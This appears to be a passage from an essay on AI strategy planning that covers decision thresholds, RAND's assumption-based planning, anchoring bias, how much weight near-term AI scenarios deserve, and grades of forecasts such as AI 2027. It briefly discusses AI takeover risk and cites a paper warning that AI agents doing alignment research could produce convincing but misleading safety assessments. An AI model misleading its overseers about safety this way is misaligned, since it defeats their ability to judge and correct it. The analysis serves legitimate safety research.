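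| World | Value of one company's tests | Value of a common standard |
|---|---|---|
| The nearcast, or only one of the two differences | 8 | 4 |
| Both differences | 2 | 9 |

Let p be the probability that both differences hold. The expected value of the tests is

8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p,

and the expected value of the standard is

4(1 − p) + 9p = 4 + 5p.

These are equal when 8 − 6p = 4 + 5p, so the threshold is p = 4/11, or about 36%. The funder should pay for the tests if p is below the threshold and for the standard if p is above it.

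The earlier estimates fall on either side of this threshold. If the funder treats slow takeoff and near-equality as unrelated and multiplies their overall probabilities, p is 30%, which makes the tests worth 6.2 and the standard 5.5. If the funder accounts for the connection between them, p is 42%, which makes the tests worth about 5.5 and the standard 6.1. Multiplying the overall probabilities would therefore lead the funder to choose the tests when the standard is worth more.

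The same calculation works for any two interventions that swap places. Let a be the advantage of the better one in the nearcast, and b the advantage of the other if the difference holds. The threshold is

p = a / (a + b).

Here a is 8 − 4 = 4 and b is 9 − 2 = 7, so the threshold is again 4/11. If one intervention is at least as good as the other in both worlds, there is no threshold, and the planner doesn't need to settle the probability. According to IAPS, better cybersecurity comes close to being such an intervention, but only up to the level at which it would upset a balance based on sabotage.

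The values of a and b are usually guesses too. If the company's tests were worth 12 in the nearcast instead of 8, the threshold would rise to 8/15, or 53%, and the funder should choose the tests even at a probability of 42%. The calculation is therefore most useful for identifying which disagreements matter. With the original values, two advisers who put p at 45% and 80% can both support the standard, but two who put it at 30% and 42% would favor different options and so have a reason to keep talking.

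Sometimes the planner can wait before choosing. At p = 42%, the best immediate choice is the standard, with an expected value of 6.1. If the funder could learn which world was coming before choosing, the expected value would be 0.58 × 8 + 0.42 × 9 = 8.42. An early and perfectly reliable warning would therefore add about 2.3, more than a third of the value of choosing now. A late warning would add less, because either project takes time.

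### Assumption-based planning

RAND's method uses such warnings in a more developed way. Dewar and colleagues developed it for the Army because projecting current trends had become dangerous in very uncertain times, such as those after the Cold War. The planner starts with an existing plan and looks for assumptions whose failure would significantly change it. The 1993 report calls these assumptions "important", and Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls them "load-bearing". An important assumption is also vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

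In one application, the researchers found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of which the Army had not stated. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have serious problems if they were not. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this was not important in RAND's sense, because sometimes fighting alone would not have changed the Army's operations. Dewar and colleagues later reviewed a published sample of the 23 and thought that only the unstated assumptions were arguably important, which is slight evidence for writing down what seems too obvious to mention.

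For each vulnerable assumption, the planner looks for a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. A shaping action is meant to prevent the failure, or to bring it about if that would be better. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. Dewar and colleagues give the example of picnic hosts who can't stop the rain but can clear a space indoors before it starts.

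One business example comes from a book by Peter Schwartz. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would cost billions of dollars and pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of the continent's gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a thaw in relations that ended the agreement and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the people who might lead the thaw. To hedge, Shell tried to cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

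The story shows how the parts fit together, but it is one success chosen by an admirer of the method. Dewar and colleagues also had to presume that Shell broadly followed its plan for the thaw. They acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and by that standard they considered it a success in the Army.

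A nearcaster can apply the three ideas to the assumption that Magma has a clear lead. A signpost might be two rivals matching Magma's best results within three months, twice in a row. Magma could shape the outcome by improving its security, so that nobody closes the gap by stealing its model. As a hedge, a funder could pay for a draft of the common standard before anyone needs it.

Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for timing. An action can wait if there will be a warning that leaves enough time to act. If no warning is likely, the action can wait only if the organisation could complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise, the organisation should consider acting now. For example, if the standard takes two years to draft but the signpost would appear only six months before companies need it, the funder should start drafting before the signpost appears.

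A hedge can also undermine the attempt to shape events. Dewar and colleagues compare this to facing a wild animal, when it is best to stand firm and look fierce. Backing away gives a head start if the animal attacks, but it may provoke the attack. Similarly, a company that openly prepares to race in case a safety agreement collapses may cause the collapse. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such hedges secret or delaying them until the attempt to shape events has clearly failed. Secrecy would be risky for AI companies, because a rival who discovered the preparations would have good reason to doubt the agreement. Delay seems safer if there is time for it.

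RAND's method differs from nearcasting in how it treats probability. Dewar and colleagues require only that a failure be plausible, and use probabilities mainly to shorten a list that has grown too long. They designed the method for the military, which they describe as risk-averse and keen to prepare for everything that could go wrong. A charity or a small research group lacks the resources for that many hedges, so it needs the probabilities and thresholds to rank them.

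### Strategic parameters

A planner can still overlook a difference, and Maas's list of strategic parameters helps with this. These are features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem AI governance is, and so which solutions are necessary or workable. He describes three types. Technical parameters include when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Deployment parameters concern who develops it and how many developers there are. Governance parameters include how well different instruments, such as laws or treaties, would work.

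Each expected difference changes the value of at least one parameter, so the planner can use the types to look for gaps. In the table above, later arrival, slower takeoff and a new paradigm are technical, while near-equal companies and government involvement mostly concern who is acting. None of the five concerns whether the instruments work. A planner who expects treaties to be much easier or harder to enforce than today should add that as a sixth difference, because enforcement affects inspections, common standards and most of what IAIA does.

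Convergence Analysis points out that the same parameter can be a fixed condition for one actor and a choice for another. A small research group has to take the number of leading companies as given, whereas a competition authority might change it by blocking a merger. The list of differences therefore depends partly on who will use the plan. A company might list government control of large training runs as an expected difference, while the government might treat it as a possible intervention in its own nearcast.

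Parameters also help people locate a disagreement. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* compares 15 approaches to the subject, including their assumptions about these parameters. Two strategists with opposite plans could use such a comparison to discover that they disagree only about takeoff speed. But a planner who starts from a list of parameters has to choose a value for each one before reasoning about what anyone should do. A nearcast takes every value from the present world, even for parameters that nobody has thought to list.

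### Whether starting from today keeps planners there

The main objection to the method also comes from those ready-made values. People who start from one figure and adjust it towards the truth often stop too soon, which psychologists call anchoring. A planner who starts from today's world might list too few differences, give them probabilities that are too low, or take "later" to mean five years instead of thirty. In the funding example, stopping at 30% when the evidence supports 42% would lead the planner to choose the wrong project.

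The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Today's world is probably harder to adjust away from than the number on the wheel, because it is a reasonable starting point for thinking about tomorrow's world, while the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

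Later experiments are more encouraging. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that warnings about anchoring and payments for accuracy changed people's answers when they had thought of the starting point themselves, but not when an experimenter had supplied it. This suggests that planners who write their own premise may correct for it more easily than those who borrow Magma, although the experiments used quiz questions, and writing a premise is a much longer task.

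In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion had less influence on experts who also gave reasons why it might be wrong. Nearcasters do something similar when they list expected differences, so this step can partly correct the anchoring that their scenario creates, but only if they take it seriously. Adding two differences in a footnote to a vivid scenario does little to correct it.

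Dewar and colleagues tried a more drastic approach because they worried that long-range military planners could not stop extrapolating from current events. They told 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. The experts saw one another's questions, revised their own and then ranked them. Fourteen finished all three rounds.

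Some of the questions concerned a world very different from the one at the time. Experts asked whether the United Nations had gained enough military power to enforce its decisions, and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. But a published question about possible rival superpowers listed the Soviet Union or Russia, a rearmed Japan and an emergent Brazil, and left out China. Although the experts had stopped assuming that the present would continue, they still drew on its concerns. The exercise also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much it reduced anchoring.

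Planning directly for 2050 would not avoid anchoring on the present, because the planner would still fill gaps with what is true today. A nearcast at least lets critics see the starting point. But it may also strengthen the anchor, since people tend to find an outcome more likely after imagining it in detail. The experiments mostly test estimates of single numbers, so they do not show which effect is larger for a strategic plan.

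A better reply to the objection is to start from several baselines. One group of planners could start from today's world and estimate the chance that a government will control the leading AI project. Another could start from a detailed US National Project and estimate the chance that companies will have regained control. Suppose the first group gives government control a 40% chance and the second gives company control 35%, which implies a 65% chance of government control if these are the only two possibilities. The 25-point gap suggests that at least one group has adjusted too little, though it doesn't show which. In the funding example, the groups would need to resolve the disagreement only if the threshold lies between their estimates.

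The groups should write their estimates before they talk, because otherwise one baseline may anchor everybody. They should also choose baselines that differ on whatever matters most to the decision. Three versions of today's world with different growth rates would share nearly all their blind spots. Dewar and colleagues report that businesses find more than six alternative worlds unwieldy, and Tetlock's experts became less accurate after exploring many futures. Two or three baselines therefore seem sensible, including today's world because the planner can describe it in most detail.

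## Deciding how much weight the near-term world deserves

A nearcast can be worth acting on even if its premise will probably turn out false, just as a smoke alarm is worth buying because it helps so much in the unlikely event of a fire. The weight a possible world deserves is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a unit of work today improves the outcome there compared with in other possible worlds.

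Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in a world like today's. The other possible worlds share the remaining 90%, so the near-term world deserves more than half the weight only if work aimed at it achieves over nine times as much as work aimed at the others. For a probability q, this threshold is (1 − q)/q, which is 3 at 25% and 1 at 50%. A world below the threshold may still deserve some effort. Stein-Perlman expects diminishing returns to studying any one world, so he wants strategists as a group to spread their work across several.

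### Why early arrival makes preparation count for more

Karnofsky offers two reasons to give weight to the near-term world. If transformative AI arrives early, people will have especially little time to react, so thinking ahead will matter more. Early arrival is also likely to take most of the world by surprise, which would give the few people already paying attention an unusually large influence.

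GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and urges heads of government to prepare beforehand. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law can respond during a change that takes five years, but not during one that takes six months.

Stein-Perlman adds that near worlds are easier to foresee and to affect. The planner can name the companies and governments likely to matter, and today's methods may still be in use. Near worlds are also more neglected, because the field of AI strategy will probably be larger later. Planners can therefore prepare for 2030 first and postpone work on 2040, since if advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2030, other people can still plan for 2040 with better information. The same reasoning favours focusing on worlds with a fast takeoff, because a slow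 one would give strategists a long time to see what was happening and work on it.

Stein-Perlman was less sure how other people's attention to AI affects leverage. When governments and large companies are trying to shape AI, one researcher has a smaller share of the influence, but a good proposal may also spread much further than when nobody was interested.

An essay on the blog Multiplier applies the leverage argument to a career choice. In its example, a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027 would make a person 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. Following estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the essay places 15% of the importance of all decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest after 2036. Over the period to the end of 2036, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking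 the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

The essay next assumes that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in the eight years after. Going straight to work then scores 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. The threefold figure is crudely adapted from answers to a different survey question and, by the essay's own account, could be totally wrong. But the choice doesn't depend much on it, because going straight to work scores higher whenever the multiplier is above 1.2.

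### How the odds of success affect tractability

Stein-Perlman suggests giving more weight to worlds where the chance of success is close to 50%, because extra effort is more likely to change the outcome there. Similarly, an extra hour of study helps a borderline student more than one who is almost certain to pass or fail. Stein-Perlman also offers a formula for the weighting.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% chance means odds of 1/3. Stein-Perlman assumes that each unit of work raises the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. Call the chance of success p and the log-odds L. Then

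L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

The rate at which work raises the chance of success is the derivative,

dp/dL = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the derivative is 1/4. Dividing by this gives the tractability of any world relative to one with even odds:

p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 4p(1 − p).

The last column of the table checks the formula against a small piece of work that raises the odds of success by a tenth.

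| Chance of success | 4p(1 − p) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.38 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a world with a 99% chance of success is as intractable as one with a 1% chance. Tractability changes little between 25% and 75%, so a rough estimate of the odds is often good enough. Lifland and Siegmann's estimates for Magma, 25% and 56%, give tractabilities of 0.75 and 0.99, so they disagree much less about tractability than about the odds.

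The planner compares two worlds by multiplying each world's probability, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose that by the time the later world arrives, six times as many people will have worked on it as on the near-term world, and that an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people working on that world.

| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
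| Chance of success | 25% | 50% |
| Tractability | 0.75 | 1 |
| Neglectedness | 6 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Early arrival gets slightly more than half the total weight, although it is only a quarter as likely. Without the difference in neglectedness, it would get about 16%. If the chance of success under early arrival were 1% instead of 25%, its weight would fall to about 0.05. So if the formula holds, extreme pessimism about success under early arrival is a reason to work on something else.

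### Where the formula breaks down

Stein-Perlman warns that the tractability formula fails for mixtures of worlds. If a planner is equally likely to be in a world with a 1% chance of success or one with a 99% chance, the average is 50% and the formula gives a tractability of 1. But work achieves very little in either world, so the true figure is 0.04.

This could matter a great deal for the Magma premise, because Lifland thought the outcome depended mostly on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose that his 25% combined a one-in-four chance that alignment is easy, with success 97% likely, and a three-in-four chance that it is hard, with success 1% likely. The tractability would be

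0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.06,

which is less than a tenth of the 0.75 above. In the two-world example, the weight of early arrival would drop from 0.90 to about 0.07. The later world could be a mixture too, of course, and then its weight would also fall. A planner should at least split each world by the difficulty of alignment before using the formula.

The formula uses a logistic curve for convenience, but Stein-Perlman weakly suspects that the true distribution has heavier tails, which would make near-hopeless worlds even less tractable. With a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, a world with a 10% chance of success has a tractability of about 0.10 instead of 0.36.

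The comparison also treats work as fully useful in one world and useless in all the others. Stein-Perlman calls this crude, because work aimed at AI arriving in 2030 should be almost as good if AI arrives in 2031. Suppose in the two-world example that work aimed at early arrival is half as useful in the later world as work designed for that world, while work aimed at later arrival is a fifth as useful in the early world as work designed for that one. The totals become 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.30 for the early work and 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.98 for the later work. This spillover helps early work more because a safety test that exists in 2027 will still exist in 2040, whereas a twenty-year research programme is no help in 2027. Work tied closely to one company or one kind of model would spill over less.

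### Whether a longer wait offers more leverage

Stein-Perlman assumes, for simplicity, that each world ends in either victory or doom. But some victories might be worth more than others, and this can change which world deserves attention. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calculates the value of work against an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future without a takeover.

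The note includes two people's estimates of that second factor. One person's estimates are 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The estimates differ widely, but both people rate the future after a 2035 arrival as the most valuable, 29% or 54% above 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The 2027 estimates are lower mainly because a very small group is more likely to seize power in that world, and the 2045 estimates are lower mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

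A longer wait also leaves time for resources to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6. By then, however, governments and other funders would probably be interested too, and might have taken the best opportunities.

Forethought concludes that the weight the near-term world deserves depends on who is planning. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI arrives soon. Funders may have more if it arrives around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should perhaps focus on AI arriving in 2045, since their work matters only if takeover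 is avoided, which is more likely if AI arrives later.

The numbers are fragile, and Forethought admits that repeating the exercise on another day could easily put 2027 first. The division by role seems more reliable, but it poses a slight problem for nearcasting, which Karnofsky devised partly to guide grants. If Forethought is right about funders, a grantmaker should be more cautious than a safety researcher about giving the near-term world extra weight.

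### Which questions can wait

In 2026, a group of AI strategy researchers proposed a different way to set priorities. They expect AI to increase the world's capacity for strategic research 100-fold, perhaps in about five years, though they consider anything from 1.5 to 15 years plausible. They argue that questions nobody has to answer before then can wait, because a little extra work on them now will hardly matter. They would postpone most work on dividing up space, legal systems for living alongside superintelligence, and the exact terms of deals with advanced AI. They would instead study the early part of the transition, such as which institutions will stop working as AI spreads.

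This proposal partly supports nearcasting, since it directs effort to the period closest to the present. But the group also wants to postpone work that imagines superintelligence arriving in a world much like ours, before any smaller changes have happened. The Magma premise is close to that scenario, although transformative AI need not be superintelligent. Most of Karnofsky's Phase 1 would still be worth working on now under the proposal, because Magma has to decide how to test its first dangerous system before it has a trustworthy one to consult. The proposal gives much more reason to postpone Phase 3, which includes questions about power between governments.

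A commenter replied that uncertainty about the future work weakens the case for waiting. Let q be the probability that at least 100 times as much work gets done on a question before anyone needs the answer. Work done today then keeps at most

(1 − q) + 0.01q

of its original value. If q is 50%, about half the value survives. If q is 90%, about 11% does. The best project on a late question might easily be more than twice as good as the best project on an early one, so at 50% it could still be the right choice.

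The commenter made a similar calculation for the field as a whole. If every doubling of effort adds the same value, a late question with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as an equally important early one, and a late question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. That is more than the minimal hedge the group had in mind.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how high q can go. The commenter thought it would rarely exceed 90%, because the people who need the help may not have access to the best AI, the answer may be needed earlier than expected, and AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. A member of the group replied that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would do far more thinking about space before anyone reached the moon.

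The group member also thought a late project should explicitly assume that no AI help arrives, since that is when the project matters. Like a nearcast, such a project would start from a premise chosen for its leverage rather than its probability. Worlds without AI help would probably go worse than worlds with it, but by Stein-Perlman's formula, a fall in the chance of success from 50% to 25% would reduce tractability by only a quarter.

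Some work can't wait, however clever later researchers are. Another commenter gave the example of monitoring and defences against biological threats, which take time to build. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, because much of the work is hard to supervise. A question is therefore safest to postpone when people will be able to recognise a wrong answer.

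### How expecting an early arrival can distort a plan

Leverage calculations normally take the probability of each world as given, but a plan can change those probabilities. A part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project raised this problem in a critique accompanying the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The consultant thought the project expected superintelligence so soon that it underrated other difficulties. In the consultant's view, *AI 2040* treats a race between the two countries as the default and pays too little attention to politics inside each one. The consultant argued that AI will cause enough domestic disruption to make both governments cautious well before superintelligence, and that safety advocates who describe a race as inevitable may help to start one.

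A small invented example shows how such a plan could backfire. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a race, and that the chance of success is 30% with a race and 60% without. The overall chance of success is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A plan for surviving the race raises the chance of success in that world to 32%, but publishing it makes a race 45% likely. The overall chance falls to

0.45 × 0.32 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.474.

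The plan works in the world it was written for but still does slight harm. A planner can reduce this risk by saying that the premise is an assumption and listing what would prevent it from coming true.

The consultant also doubted that takeoff would be so sharp, because AI's measured abilities had grown much faster than its effects on the world and the consultant saw no good reason to assume the next decade would be different. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had questioned the idea of a sharp takeoff before accepting it, and that companies' use of AI to speed up their own AI research was a real-world effect, probably the most important one. Later evidence supports the reply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps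 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is weaker evidence about how quickly AI will change the rest of the economy, and it doesn't address the worry about self-fulfilling plans.

### When the near-term world becomes the likely one

The leverage argument was originally a reason to prepare for something improbable. Some forecasters no longer need it because they think early arrival is likely. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If early arrival has a 70% chance, it deserves more than half the weight as long as its leverage is above 0.43, so a planner should give it priority even if work on that scenario achieves only half as much as work on others.

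Early arrival should become less neglected as more people come to expect it, so the planner can't keep giving it the old sixfold advantage for neglectedness. In the two-world example, raising the probability of early arrival to 70% and removing that advantage gives weights of 0.525 for early arrival and 0.30 for later arrival. Early arrival still gets about 64% of the total weight, now because it is likely rather than because it is neglected.

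Long projects lose the most value from the change. If a project takes five years to pay off and there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, it loses about a fifth of its value and needs to be 1.25 times as good as a quick alternative. If the chance is 70%, it needs to be more than three times as good. A new degree or research field will seldom pass that test, though a security improvement that takes four months might.

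Some of the expected differences also become less important. The planner can worry less about what a long wait would do to today's companies and methods, but should check more carefully whether a company in Magma's position has six months to spare. The fast takeoff in Karnofsky's premise may also need less correction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the recent evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect progress to accelerate afterwards. The second conclusion depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without more computing power.

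Delaying AI development becomes more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A nearcaster who has treated Magma's spare months as fixed should now ask who could extend them.

In this example, there is still a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives later, which would give people time to correct many of today's mistakes. But they couldn't easily recover money that funders had already spent, or the trust of officials who had heard that AI would transform the world by 2028 and then saw that it didn't. To limit these losses, a funder can keep some money in reserve, and an adviser can give officials a probability instead of a date.

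## Scoring the predicted events and revising the forecast

A planner who has written dated, checkable events can grade them as the dates pass and then revise the chance of an early arrival. For a yes-or-no event with a probability, the usual grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores

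(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. For a quantity such as revenue, the planner can check whether the outcome fell inside the range the forecaster gave.

A scenario follows a single path and usually attaches no probabilities to it, so neither grade suits it. Graders can instead ask how fast the world is moving along that path.

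### The pace of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario they had co-written by calculating a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted. The measurable predictions about 2025 gave a multiplier of roughly 0.65, and different ways of combining the results gave between 0.58 and 0.66.

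To turn a multiplier into a date, take an event that the scenario puts m months after its publication in April 2025. If the pace stays at k, the event arrives after m/k months. For an event in January 2027, m is 21, so

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027, and

21 / 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not fully accept this extrapolation, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years. Adjusting for this slower growth, they estimated that the transition would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

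The 65% depends on how the graders average. When they averaged over single predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose the seven compute predictions have an average pace of 0.95, and the other eight fall into four categories of two, each with an average of 0.575. The average over predictions is

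(7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575) / 15 = 0.75,

but the average over the five categories is

(0.95 + 4 × 0.575) / 5 = 0.65.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they were more uncertain about what AI could do with computing power than about how much of it companies would have. Their choice seems right for their purpose. A writer can make any scenario look more accurate by adding predictions about whatever is easiest to extrapolate, and grading by category limits this.

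The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was predicted to reach $18 billion and reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a company worth that much in June.

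Two other results show how much a grade can depend on how the prediction was recorded. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the programming tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled human would need. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The same measurements could therefore mean that AI was on schedule or a third behind, so a planner who wants to avoid disputes over the grade should write down the predicted numbers as well as plotting them.

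The other difficult result was uplift, or how much AI speeds up research on AI software. It came out well behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Suppose a forecaster believes AI is speeding up research by 20% and predicts 40% by the end of the year. Later evidence suggests that the speed-up was really 5% at the start and has reached 20%. Uplift has only now reached the level where the forecast began, so the multiplier is zero. But the speed-up grew by 15 percentage points, not far short of the predicted 20. The forecaster's main error was about the starting level, which calls for a different correction than an error about the rate of change.

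### Later grades and the parts without numbers

By July 2026 more data had come in, and Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the aggregate to about 75%. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on which metrics were included and how they were combined. Some of this increase may not reflect faster progress, because the AI Futures Project had meanwhile dropped its older predictions from the evaluation. These included the predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the SWE-bench prediction had been one of the worst misses.

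The authors also expected a multiplier below 1. Alexander called the scenario "80th percentile fast", which implied about an 80% chance of slower progress. A grade of 75% is therefore consistent with their forecast, though it is evidence against the view of readers who took 2027 as a firm date.

The authors gave most of their descriptive passages good marks, but these marks are less informative. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it broadly accurate that many companies would find ways to fit unreliable agents into their work, but the scenario set no threshold for "many". They were stricter about the race between the top American companies, where they thought the real gap was more like zero to two months than the scenario's three to nine. They also thought the scenario's prediction for mid-2026 was wrong, since China had apparently not brought its AI projects together under the state.

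FutureSearch, one of the groups that contributed to the original forecasts for *AI 2027*, published a separate check of the scenario. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists passages that resemble later events. In one fairly close match, the scenario has a model that becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way. A looser match pairs the scenario's "AI safety sympathizers", whom their employer sidelines or fires, with the American government's attempt to label the whole of Anthropic a supply chain risk.

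FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score, because nobody can count how many details were right or measure how close they were. A reader who looks for resemblances will also find more of them than one who lists every claim before checking any. In response to its own examples, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman programmers by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

### How other forecasters did

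A score of 75% is easier to interpret if we know how well other people forecast the same period. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group, published an analysis of the results that it wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
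|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
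| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on the effects outside them. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

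They also had to say how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously. All three ratings went up, so the Brier score of the median forecasts is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth, about persuasion, had no answer, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

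For a strategist, the most useful finding is that forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean, and it gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil expects advanced AI to take decades because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to it, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts cannot settle that dispute.

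### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including some about five pairs of tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In August she scored all ten forecasts on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

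| Area | Task at 80% | August status | Task at 20% | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
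| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecast. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Games were a little ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

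Her figure is an impression rather than a calculation, and a simple count gives it only weak support. If her probabilities were right, the expected number of tasks done by December is

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.

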